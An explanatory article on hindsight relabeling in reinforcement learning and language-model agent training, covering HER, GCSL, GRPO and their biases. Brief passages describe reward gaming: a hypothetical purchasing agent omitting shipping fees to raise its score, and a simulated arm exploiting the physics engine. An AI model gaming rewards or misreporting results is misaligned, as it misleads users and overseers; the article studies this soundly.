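# Hindsight relabeling: rewriting the instruction to match what the model did

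## Goals, instructions and why failed attempts teach little

Hindsight relabeling is a technique for training artificial intelligence systems on their own failures. When a system tries to carry out an instruction and produces something else, the technique keeps the output, replaces the instruction with one that the output does fulfill, and trains the system on the new pair. Researchers developed it for robots that learn to reach goals, and now also apply it to language models (systems that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time), software agents that run on language models, and robots that take spoken or written commands.

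*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), a paper on training software agents, describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and identifies one just above a price cap. Suppose the instruction was to find a supplier that sells a part for less than $50, and the cheapest of the seven charges $52. The agent failed, but it read every price correctly and picked out the lowest, so its work would be a faultless response to a request to find the cheapest of these seven suppliers and state its price. The request that the agent received is the original instruction, and the request that fits the finished work is the hindsight instruction. The relabeler is the rule, program or model that writes the hindsight instruction.

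### The vocabulary, in one example

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action a in each situation s, written π(a | s). After viewing six suppliers' pages, the purchasing agent's policy might give 90% to opening the seventh and 10% to stopping with a report. For a language model, the actions are tokens and the situation is all the text so far.

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an additional input: π(a | s, g). After reading the same six pages and finding a best price of $55, the agent should stop if the goal is to find any supplier under $60, but continue if the goal is to find the cheapest of the seven. Every model that follows instructions is goal-conditioned in this sense, with the instruction as the goal, which is why an idea from robotics could be applied to language models.

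The trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Ding writes it as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. For example, the agent notes that it should compare prices, opens a page, and reads that the first supplier charges $61. The reward is a number that scores the attempt, here 1 if the supplier in the agent's report charges less than $50 and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that only full success earns it, so most attempts at a hard task get the same score of 0.

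Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an instruction and an output, and makes that output more likely for that instruction. It has no separate signal for failure, so if a training pair matches the under-$50 instruction with the $52 supplier, the model learns to exceed the price cap. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The purchasing agent would try the task many times and become more likely to repeat whatever it did before receiving a reward of 1.

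Data is on-policy when the current policy produced it and off-policy when another policy did, such as an older version of the model. People who tune language models use the terms more loosely. In the glossary of Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (*Appendix A Definitions*), output from the same edition of the model still counts as on-policy. Relabeled data is off-policy in the strict sense even when the current model produced it, because a goal-conditioned policy generally acts differently under different goals (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*). An agent told to find the cheapest of seven suppliers might have opened the pages in a different order, or sorted a price list and opened none of them. Learning from the relabeled run therefore calls for a training method that can use off-policy data.

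### Sixteen failures and no lesson

Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the 16th power, or about 85%.

Many current training methods learn by comparing such attempts with one another. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model makes a group of attempts at each instruction, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. With one success in 16, the average is 0.0625. The successful attempt is 0.9375 above the average and each failure is 0.0625 below it, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. (The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.) When all 16 fail, every reward equals the average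 and every difference is zero, so the attempts use computing time without changing the model's parameters.

An instruction that the model always fulfills has the same effect. If the model's success rate is p, the chance that a group of G attempts will all succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives this formula and reports a measurement in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answered 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any training of this kind. On 51.4% of them, its eight answers were all right or all wrong. Uniform sampling from that pool would spend about half of its effort on problems that provide no signal.

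When an agent rarely succeeds, a small improvement in its success rate can greatly increase its share of useful groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) approximates the chance of a useful group as G times p when p is small. An agent that moves from 1% to 2% raises its share of useful groups from 15% to 28%. At a tenth of a percent the share is under 2%, and at zero no number of attempts helps. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a model practically never solves within its group of attempts the "dead zone". A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems within 16 tries.

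### The usual remedies and what they cost

The simplest response is to fine-tune only on the successful runs. Developers of software agents do this routinely and call it rejection sampling. In *Marathoner* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three software environments, and 40,820 runs passed every test. If it attempted each task once per environment, about a quarter of its 159,000 runs succeeded. According to Ding, rejection sampling usually discards 60–75% of all runs. The successful runs also come disproportionately from tasks that the model could already do.

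Discarding failed runs is wasteful, but training on them can make a model worse. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), fine-tuning the language model GLM-4.6 on 1,181 unfiltered runs cut its average benchmark score from 0.405 to 0.205, while the same number of filtered runs raised it to 0.421. However, when Ding fine-tuned several models on unaltered failed runs, they improved, though by less than models trained only on successes. Much depends on what is wrong with the runs. A run full of invented facts is a bad example under any instruction, whereas the purchasing agent's run is a bad example only under its original instruction. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 trajectories in which at most 24% of the steps in unsolved runs were classed as mistakes. The sample is small, but it suggests that discarding whole runs loses a lot of sound work.

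Another option is to draw more attempts, or to focus them on instructions likely to give mixed rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates attempts for more instructions than it needs and drops those where every attempt gets the same reward. In Koyluoglu's comparison, DAPO needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy as a method that predicts before generation which problems will give mixed results. But Koyluoglu also notes that no choice of problems can create a signal on a problem with a success rate of zero, so the model still learns nothing from the hardest instructions.

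A designer can instead shape the reward so that the agent earns more as it gets closer to the goal. The purchasing agent might lose a point for every dollar above the cap. Someone must then define "closer", and the agent will pursue that definition, including its loopholes. If the reward depends on the price in the report, for example, the agent can also raise its reward by leaving out the shipping fee. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought relabeling to deep reinforcement learning, tested shaped rewards on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide or lift an object to a target. The researchers tried several rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and the arm learned none of the three tasks. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction earned a lower reward than doing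 nothing. Those reward formulas were simple, and the researchers concede that every problem has some reward that makes it easy. But finding that reward takes detailed knowledge of the task, and they suspect that scripting the behavior directly would sometimes be no harder.

Partial credit is a milder form of shaping that suits instructions with several requirements. Suppose the part must cost less than $50, arrive within a week and carry a two-year warranty. An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the three results, each 0 or 1, so a single miss gives 0. Partial credit averages them. If one agent finds a part that meets the price and warranty requirements but arrives late, and another finds one that arrives on time with the warranty but costs $52, both score two thirds. A method that compares rewards treats them as equals. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Replay Failures as Successes*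 that such averages hide the cause of a failure and can lead a model to neglect some requirements. Meeting any one requirement does raise the average, so over many attempts the model still learns something about all of them. But it can also raise its average by perfecting the easy requirements and giving up on the hard one, which is a poor outcome for a user who needs all three.

### The relabeling step

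Hindsight relabeling leaves the scoring rule alone and changes the question. Let g be the original instruction, τ the trajectory and g′ the hindsight instruction. The step is

(g, τ) → (g′, τ)

For reinforcement learning the rewards change along with the goal. Matthews and colleagues write the trajectory out as situations s, actions a and rewards r, and let R(s, g) stand for the reward for reaching situation s under goal g:

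(g, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T, a_T, r_T) → (g′, s₁, a₁, R(s₂, g′), …, s_T, a_T, R(s_T₊₁, g′))

Relabeling replaces the goal and keeps every situation and action. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. The supplier's page shows $52 whatever the visitor is looking for. Relabeling does require a way to work out the reward under the new goal. Matthews and colleagues illustrate the gain with a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The same walk is a successful example of walking to the dentist, an unsuccessful but useful example for a gym down a road along the way, and a negative example for the office.

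The argument applies slightly less well to language-model agents, because their trajectories contain written thoughts. If the purchasing agent wrote at the fourth supplier that the price was "still above $50", that remark stays in the trajectory even though the hindsight instruction mentions no price cap.

The new pair also demonstrates only how to search, read prices and compare them, not how to find a part for less than $50. The agent gets better at the original task only if its policy transfers those skills to the original instruction, which relabeling alone does not guarantee.

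Applying the step involves three choices. The first is who or what writes g′. For a robot arm, a line of code can set the new goal to the place where the object came to rest. A free-form request needs a relabeler that can read a trajectory and describe it truthfully. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that takes both images and text does this for failed robot attempts. The second choice is which attempts to keep, because a crashed run may have achieved nothing that anyone would ask for. The third is whether to train by supervised fine-tuning on the new pairs or by reinforcement learning with the new rewards. Four methods illustrate how widely these choices vary.

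| Method | Who writes g′ | Attempts for relabeling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Experience Replay, Andrychowicz and colleagues | A fixed rule that reads the goal off a situation in the episode | All episodes | Off-policy reinforcement learning |
| Hindsight instruction Replay, Zhang and colleagues | A program that deletes unmet requirements, with a language model as judge of the vaguer ones | Two failures per group, at first the more varied ones, later those that meet more requirements | Reinforcement learning on original and new pairs |
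| *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* | A vision-language model | Failed robot attempts | Reinforcement learning |
| AgentHER, Ding | A language model, with a second model as check | Failed runs without major reasoning errors | Supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between pairs |

### Where the idea came from

The practice of learning about one goal while pursuing another is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied agents whose goal keeps changing, as a delivery robot's does. The method estimates DG(s, a, g), the number of steps from situation s to goal g if the agent begins with action a. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, explains the part that anticipates relabeling, "all-goals updating". After one step from s to s′, the agent corrects its estimate for every goal g,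 whichever goal it was seeking:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g))

Here α sets the size of the correction. The extra work does not speed up learning for the current goal, but it prepares the agent for the others. When goals changed, the method needed about a tenth of the data that standard Q-learning did. However, it requires a table with an entry for every combination of situation, action and goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced separate estimates with a single function V(s, g), which predicts future reward from situation and goal together and can generalize to goals not seen in training. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it only on goals in three of the rooms, and the resulting policy could reach goals in the fourth. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues used this design and trained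 it on goals that the agent had actually reached in each episode.

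## Replaying a failed episode under the goal it reached

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which Matthews and colleagues call the most common form of goal relabeling, also stores a failed episode as a success at the goal it reached. In the example that motivates it, a hockey shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further right, so HER also stores it as a successful shot at a net in that position.

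### The algorithm

In the formulation of Andrychowicz and colleagues, each goal g has a test f_g(s) that gives 1 if situation s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The reward for an action that leads to situation s′ is

r = −[f_g(s′) = 0]

The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, so the agent loses a point for every step that leaves the goal unmet. The method also needs a mapping m that takes any situation s and returns a goal that s satisfies. For a robot arm that moves a box, m(s) is the position of the box in s.

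Training repeats a loop:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting situation. The policy acts toward g for one episode (a single attempt of fixed length), with some random noise so that it tries new actions.
2. Store each step in a replay buffer, a large memory of past steps, together with g and the reward under g.
3. Pick further goals g′ from the episode. The simplest version uses only m(s_T), the goal that the final situation satisfies.
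4. Recompute the reward of each step under g′ and store the step again with g′ in place of g.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer and train on them with an off-policy method.

The off-policy methods in the paper estimate Q(s, a, g), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s while pursuing g. For each stored step, training moves this estimate toward the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)

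where γ, set to 0.98, makes later rewards count slightly less. The recorded step supplies only r and s′. Everything after s′ comes from the current estimates, so it does not matter which goal the agent was pursuing at the time. Deep Q-Networks (DQN) apply this rule when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) extends it to continuous movements by training a second network to output the action with the highest estimated value.

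Replacing the goal fails, however, if the goal changes how the environment responds to actions. For example, a warehouse might unlock only the door to a robot's assigned room. A robot assigned to room A goes through door A, overshoots and ends up in room B behind it. If the episode is replayed with room B as the goal, the robot learns to reach B through door A. But a robot assigned to room B would find door A locked, so it could not take the recorded step.

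### Four bits by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which the state is a row of n bits, action i flips bit i, and an episode lasts n steps. In a four-bit game that starts at 0000 with the goal 0111, an untrained agent might flip bits 1, 2 and 3, and then bit 2 again.

| Step | Before | Action | After | Reward for 0111 | Reward for 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
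| 1 | 0000 | Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | Flip bit 2 | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1100 | Flip bit 3 | 1110 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1110 | Flip bit 2 | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal every reward is −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one flip to another. Under the hindsight goal 1010, the reward for the last step is 0. If we ignore the discount and count rewards only until the goal is reached, the agent learns that flipping bit 2 in 1110 has a value of 0. It then learns that flipping bit 3 in 1100 has a value of −1, because that flip gets a reward of −1 and the next one reaches the goal.

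Flipping bit 2 in 1000 was a detour, and its value is −2. If the agent flips bit 3 in 1000 during another episode, it reaches 1010 in one step, so that action gets a value of 0 and the maximum in the formula selects it. Q-learning can therefore find a shorter path than the one in the episode, whereas a policy that imitated the relabeled episode would copy the detour.

This episode contains nothing about bit 4, which the original goal requires. But a neural network can learn from many relabeled episodes the general pattern of flipping any bit that differs from the goal, and apply it to goals it has never reached.

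With four bits there are only 16 situations, so random flips would soon reach the goal. With 40 bits there are about a trillion, and one episode visits at most 41 of them. In the experiment, DQN alone solved the game for up to 13 bits, and DQN with HER solved it for up to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus for visiting new situations would not help, because there are too many of them. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal does solve this game, since every correct flip reduces the distance, but robot tasks are rarely so simple.

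### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, the target lay out of reach on a slippery table, so the arm had to hit a puck with the right force. In the pick-and-place task, it had to grasp a box and lift it to a point in the air. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm in the sliding task.

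In five training runs per method, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rare situations helped somewhat, but only on sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly. Training on eight processor cores took 2.5 hours for pushing and pick-and-place and 6 hours for sliding.

The binary reward was not sufficient by itself. In pick-and-place, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers could not train any policy otherwise. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets lay on the table and others in the air. Even a sparse reward can have loopholes. In the pushing task, the arm learned to press the box into the simulated table so that the physics engine ejected it onto the target, so the researchers added a penalty for overlapping objects.

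With the distance-based rewards described earlier, DDPG failed all three tasks, even with HER. That result depended on the set-up. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), much of the same team, tested similar arm tasks and a simulated hand with 24 joints. DDPG with HER learned from distance-based rewards in these tests, though it worked better with sparse ones, while DDPG alone usually did better with distance-based rewards. The researchers suggest that a sparse reward is simpler to predict and doesn't favor a particular strategy. For example, it may be best to grasp an object properly before turning it, but a distance-based reward favors turning it toward the goal immediately.

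DDPG with HER did much better than DDPG alone even when every episode had the same goal. It learned faster with varied goals, however, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even for a user who needs only one. In the published NIPS 2017 reviews, one reviewer doubted this advice because the two experiments measured success on different goals, and the fixed goal may have been unusually hard.

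Finally, the team transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical Fetch robot without further training on the robot. The policy succeeded in only two of five trials because it was sensitive to small errors in the estimated position of the box. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five. The test was modest because a camera system located the box only at the start of each episode, after which the policy ran in simulation and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles.

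### Which goals to replay

Each stored step can receive several hindsight goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them. The number of relabeled copies of each original step is called k.

| Strategy | Source of the hindsight goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The last situation of the episode | Pushing and pick-and-place almost perfect |
| Future | k random situations from later in the episode | All three tasks almost perfect with k at 4 or 8 |
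| Episode | k random situations from anywhere in the episode | Pushing and pick-and-place almost perfect |
| Random | k random situations from all training so far | No task solved reliably |

The bit-flipping episode suggests why "future" works best. For step 3, which turns 1100 into 1110, "future" can pick 1110 or 1010, and the step leads to both. "Episode" might pick 1000, which the agent has already left. "Random" usually picks a goal unrelated to the step, so the reward is −1 again.

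With k at 4, relabeled steps make up 80% of the data. Performance fell when k went above 8 because too few steps kept their original goals. The agent still has to practice the goals it will face in use, which are not always the ones it reaches in training.

The "future" strategy still treats all later situations as equally useful. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (Luu and Yoo, 2021) instead favors goals for which the current estimate of Q is furthest from its target, because a larger error should leave more to learn. Across four simulated tasks, this method needed about 2.9 times fewer samples than plain HER. *ACDC* (2026) selects whole episodes, scoring each for diversity and quality and shifting the balance between the two as the agent's success rate changes.

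### How much the designer must know

One of the NIPS reviewers liked the idea but worried that it is "rarely applicable" without "a tremendous amount of task insight". The reviewer gave the example of a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal. The designer would have to guide the robot to the ball, then get its foot to touch the ball, and then guide its aim.

HER can learn from a badly aimed kick by treating the place where the ball stopped as the goal. It helps much less when the agent hasn't yet touched the object. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) describes what happens when an arm never touches the box. The box stays where it was, so every hindsight goal is that same position and every relabeled step earns the top reward. The paper also adds an action to the bit-flipping game that changes nothing and ends the episode,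 and relabeling always counts this action as a success. The reward is correct, because doing nothing does leave a box where it is, but it causes harm when the network generalizes from these easy successes to goals that require movement.

Manela and Biess filter out any relabeled step whose goal was already met before the action. This removes misleading data, but it cannot make the foot reach the ball. The agent still has to find the ball through exploration, or the designer has to set up the contact, as in the pick-and-place episodes that began with a box in the gripper.

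The same reviewer also compared HER to potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus to the reward for moving to a more promising situation:

bonus = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is a score that the designer assigns to each situation. The reviewer suspected that both techniques depend on someone identifying useful subgoals, and asked which would make better use of the same ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues pointed to their experiments with distance-based rewards, but the reviewer replied that those rewards were not potential-based. The formula they tested was

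r = λ · |g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where s and s′ stand for the object's position before and after the action. With λ at 1 it does reward the change in distance, much as a potential would. However, it replaces the binary reward instead of adding to it, so the comparison that the reviewer asked for was missing. HER does need less from the designer than a score for every situation. The designer names the part of the situation that counts as the goal, and the episodes supply the intermediate goals.

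Choosing which part of a situation counts as the goal still takes some insight. If the goal is the complete situation, a robot moving a box must reproduce its own joint angles as well as the box's position. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) let the user specify which variables define success. A reached situation then counts as an example of reaching any situation that matches it on those variables. This improved results where irrelevant variables had held learning back, and one model could handle several definitions of success without retraining.

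Some tasks, such as running fast while using little energy, have no target situation. For these, *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) relabels an episode with the task that best explains it, instead of the goal it reached. It finds that task with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere except the goal, the method gives the same result as HER's "final" strategy. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach and finds that relabeling with a few well-chosen tasks works better than relabeling with many random ones. Relabeling can therefore work for tasks without a target situation, provided that someone can compute the reward for each candidate task.

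The policy must also receive the goal as an input. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) studies agents that instead have to infer a hidden task from experience. These agents infer the task from a batch of steps that are supposed to share one, so giving each step its own hindsight goal would fail. The paper therefore relabels each batch with a single task.

### An implicit curriculum, and goals beyond its reach

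Andrychowicz and colleagues describe HER as an implicit curriculum because the goals get harder without anyone having to write a schedule of exercises or arrange special starting positions. At first the arm only nudges the box, so the hindsight goals lie a few centimeters from where the box started. Once the policy learns to reach those goals, its episodes end in more varied places, and the new hindsight goals are harder.

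Nothing in this curriculum directs the agent toward the original goal. Relabeling changes what the agent learns from an episode, but the agent still acts under the original goal, and if that goal is far away, it may wander near the start indefinitely. In a long maze, for example, it can become very good at moving around the first corridor without ever finding the exit. Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, note that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance.

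One solution is to change the goal before the episode as well as after it. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, assume that a policy does about equally well on nearby goals. If T is a set of practice tasks and T* the set of desired ones, then performance on the desired tasks is at least

V(T) − L · D(T, T*)

where V is the policy's expected reward, D is the distance between the two sets and L measures how quickly performance can change with distance. Their method picks practice goals from places that the agent has already visited, favoring those that it can reach and that lie close to the desired goals. The agent then acts under these goals, and HER relabels the results as usual. On simulated arm tasks this needed substantially fewer samples than HER alone.

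Lyu and Sato combine HER with data from reversed steps. In a maze where every move is reversible, a step from one place to another also shows how to get back, so they store each step in both directions, with a place visited earlier as the goal of the reversed one. This made learning faster and more stable in several mazes, but the method requires a rule for computing the reverse action. Many physical tasks have no such rule because some outcomes, such as spilled water, can't be undone by running the robot arm backward.

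Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that relabeling leaves part of the data unused. An episode that passes through several places shows that the agent can reach them, and some may be on the way to the original goal. For a step in that episode, their method checks what a slightly older copy of the policy would do to reach each of several visited places. It averages those choices and pulls the policy for the original goal toward the average. It also trains the policy to imitate relabeled steps, but the averaging contributed more.

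The method builds on soft actor-critic, another off-policy algorithm. Compared with soft actor-critic plus HER, it raised success from 9.4% to 60.5% on pushing, from 10.8% to 35.4% on pick-and-place, and from 17.6% to 75.5% on placing a simulated hand's fingertips. HER had solved pushing almost perfectly in 2017, so these figures probably reflect how fast each method learns under one training budget more than how well it can eventually do. In an L-shaped maze, only the new method reached the desired area in the far corner. Its theory assumes that an agent can move between any two situations that satisfy the same goal, which holds for turning around in a corridor but not after dropping a fragile part.

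### When success was luck

Relabeling can misrepresent the world even if the goal has no influence on it, because HER picks the hindsight goal based on what happened. Plappert and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, though they had not noticed it in practice.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, give the example of a shortcut that stops a robot 75% of the time. A place beyond the shortcut can become a hindsight goal only in the 25% of episodes where the robot got through. Leaving out some of the conditions in their formula, the chance of an outcome s′ among steps relabeled with g′ is

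P(s′ | s, a, g′) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g′ | s′) / P(g′ | s, a)

Let q be the chance of picking a particular place as the hindsight goal once the robot has made it through the shortcut. Before the outcome is known, the chance that this place will be picked is 0.25q, so the formula gives 0.25 · q / 0.25q = 1. In the steps relabeled with that goal, the shortcut never fails. Steps that keep their original goals record the failures, but with k at 4 they make up only a fifth of the data. The resulting policy takes too many risks, and in one simulation the robot learned to run red lights.

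*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which one action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. HER credits the action with reaching wherever the agent lands. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER overestimates the action's value for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that HER has no such bias if each action has a single certain outcome and every goal is reachable from every starting point. Many simulated robot tasks nearly meet these conditions, which helps explain why the early experiments went so well.

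Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by giving less weight to relabeled steps whose outcome made the chosen goal more likely. A simulated robot that threw a ball in occasional wind hit its target 75% of the time with this correction and 55% with plain HER. On tasks without randomness, the two performed equally well. A physical robot that had to drive around obstacles reached six of ten goals with the correction and four of ten without it, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence. The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

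### Looking several steps ahead

The training target described earlier uses one recorded reward plus an estimate of later rewards, so the effect of a success spreads back through an episode one step at a time. Adding up several recorded rewards before using the estimate is a common way to speed this up. This is risky with relabeled data because the agent chose the later actions for another goal.

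In the bit-flipping episode, the rewards for the goal 1010 add up to −3 from the first step onward. The first flip was a good one, though. Its true value is −1, because flipping bit 3 next would have completed the goal. A one-step target can give that value because it uses the value of the best next action, whereas a four-step target counts the unnecessary flips that followed against the first one.

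Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error that builds up on the way to the goal from the error that builds up after the agent reaches it. The second matters because a robot often has to keep an object in place, so a puck that slides across the target does not count as a success. They limit the error at the goal by truncating the targets. For the path to the goal, they train toward the higher multi-step targets, reasoning that an unusually high total probably came from actions better than the policy's own. With these changes, learning remained stable with targets of up to ten steps, whereas many earlier methods stop at three. Wu and Chen tested only environments without randomness. In a random environment, a high total may only reflect luck, and favoring such totals could make HER's optimism worse.

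## What imitation of relabeled episodes learns, and when it makes a policy worse

Hindsight Experience Replay needs Q, an estimate of future reward, to learn from relabeled episodes. Outcome-conditioned imitation is simpler and does not need Q. It labels each recorded step with an outcome the episode later reached, and trains the policy to repeat the recorded action whenever that outcome is the goal. Supervised fine-tuning on relabeled instructions, as in AgentHER, works the same way, with the hindsight instruction as the outcome.

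### Relabel, then imitate

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, call their version goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a goal and let the current policy act toward it for one episode.
2. For every pair of moments in the episode, store the earlier situation, the agent's action there, the later situation as the goal, and the number of steps between the two.
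3. Train the policy by supervised learning on everything stored so far.

Training maximizes the mean, over all stored steps, of

log π(a | s, e)

where e is the outcome. In GCSL, e consists of the goal and the number of steps left to reach it. The logarithm is 0 if the policy is certain to repeat the recorded action, and it falls without limit as the probability of that action approaches zero. An episode of 50 steps supplies 1,225 examples, and none of them needs a reward.

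The number of steps matters because recorded episodes contain detours, such as the three flips from 1000 to 1010 in the bit-flipping game. GCSL correctly stores the first of those flips as a good way to reach 1010 in exactly three steps. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a relabeled episode is a perfect example for GCSL's objective, which is only to be at the goal when time runs out, but not a perfect example of arriving as soon as possible.

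Two related methods use rewards as outcomes. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the policy receives a command, such as a total reward to collect and a number of steps to collect it in. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) put this method into practice. Decision Transformer (2021) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the episode so far and the total reward that should still follow. *RvS* (2021) treats goals and rewards as two kinds of outcome in one framework.

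GCSL did better than several standard reinforcement learning methods on simulated robot tasks, and Ghosh and colleagues proved two results about it. One concerns deterministic worlds, where each action has a single certain effect. There, a policy that fits the relabeled data perfectly reaches its goals as reliably as any policy could, provided that the data-collecting policy had some chance of taking every action. The other result holds in any world:

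J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

Here J is the rate at which the policy reaches its goals, J_GCSL is the imitation objective summed over an episode of T steps, α is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and C is a constant. Imitation therefore raises a lower bound on success, but raising the bound does not always raise success itself, even in a very small game.

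### What the policy learns, by Bayes' rule

Let β(a | s) be the share of recorded steps in situation s where the agent took action a, whatever its goal was at the time. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the objective is highest when the policy matches the frequency of each action among the steps that led to e. Bayes' rule gives that frequency:

π(a | s, e) = β(a | s) · P(e | s, a) / P(e | s)

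The denominator is the same for every action, so an action's probability is proportional to how often it appears in the data times the chance that it leads to e. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this chance is a Q-function with a reward for reaching e. Imitation therefore weights each action's frequency in the data by its Q-value, without computing that value explicitly. Q-learning instead picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value, regardless of how often it appears in the data.

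Consider a game with one move. Action A wins with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. An agent that picks at random plays 100 games, with these results on average:

| | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 45 | 5 |
| Action B | 5 | 45 |

Relabeling turns the 50 wins into examples for the command "win" and the 50 losses into examples for "lose". Of the 50 wins, 45 came from A and five from B, so the policy learns to pick A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time when given the command "win". It then wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is a large improvement on 0.5 but less than the 0.9 it would get by always picking A.

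### When the agent trains on its own mixture of commands

One might expect the next round to close the gap. Whether it does depends on the commands that the agent receives while it collects new data. Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting each round into two steps. The averaging step merges the policies for all commands into one:

β(a | s) = Σ β(a | s, e′) · p(e′ | s), summed over the commands e′

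Here p(e′ | s) is the chance that the agent was following command e′ when it was in situation s. The improvement step then multiplies this average by the chance that each action leads to the outcome, as in Bayes' rule above. The resulting policy is always at least as good as the average, but the average can be much worse than the policies it combines.

Suppose half of the commands are "win" and half are "lose". After the first round, the agent picks A 90% of the time on "win" and 10% of the time on "lose". Across all commands it picks A 50% of the time, as in random play, so every later round produces the same policy and the agent stays at 0.82.

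If the agent starts with the best possible policy, which always picks A on "win" and B on "lose", it again picks A 50% of the time on average. One round of relabeling therefore lowers its success rate from 0.90 to 0.82, even though the imitation objective rises. B sometimes wins by chance, and those episodes are relabeled "win". The best policy never picks B on "win", so it gives those episodes zero probability and its score on the objective is minus infinity.

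Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, analyze this game for any degree of randomness. When the better action succeeds only 60% of the time, training that starts from the best policy lowers the success rate from 60% to 52%. They also prove, more generally, that repeated rounds can never settle on the best policy for two goals if, with one step left, the goals call for different actions but every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

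Unequal commands can make the problem worse. The table shows the chance of success after each round if each round trains only on fresh games.

| | Half "win", half "lose" | Nine "win" for each "lose" | Only "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 50% on both | 50% on both | 50% |
| After round 1 | 82% on both | 82% on both | 82% |
| After round 2 | 82% on both | 88% on "win", 63% on "lose" | 89% |
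| After round 3 | 82% on both | 89% on "win", 47% on "lose" | 90% |

In the middle column, most of the recorded games come from an agent trying to win, so the average moves toward A. The few losses in the data also increasingly come from A, so the policy learns to pick A even when told to lose. By the third round, when told to lose, it loses less often than random play would.

A simple fix is to pick the most probable action instead of sampling one. This works perfectly in the game when the "win" and "lose" commands are equally frequent, since A is the most probable action for "win" and B for "lose". With nine "win" commands for each "lose", it fails by the third round, when A has become the more probable action for "lose" too.

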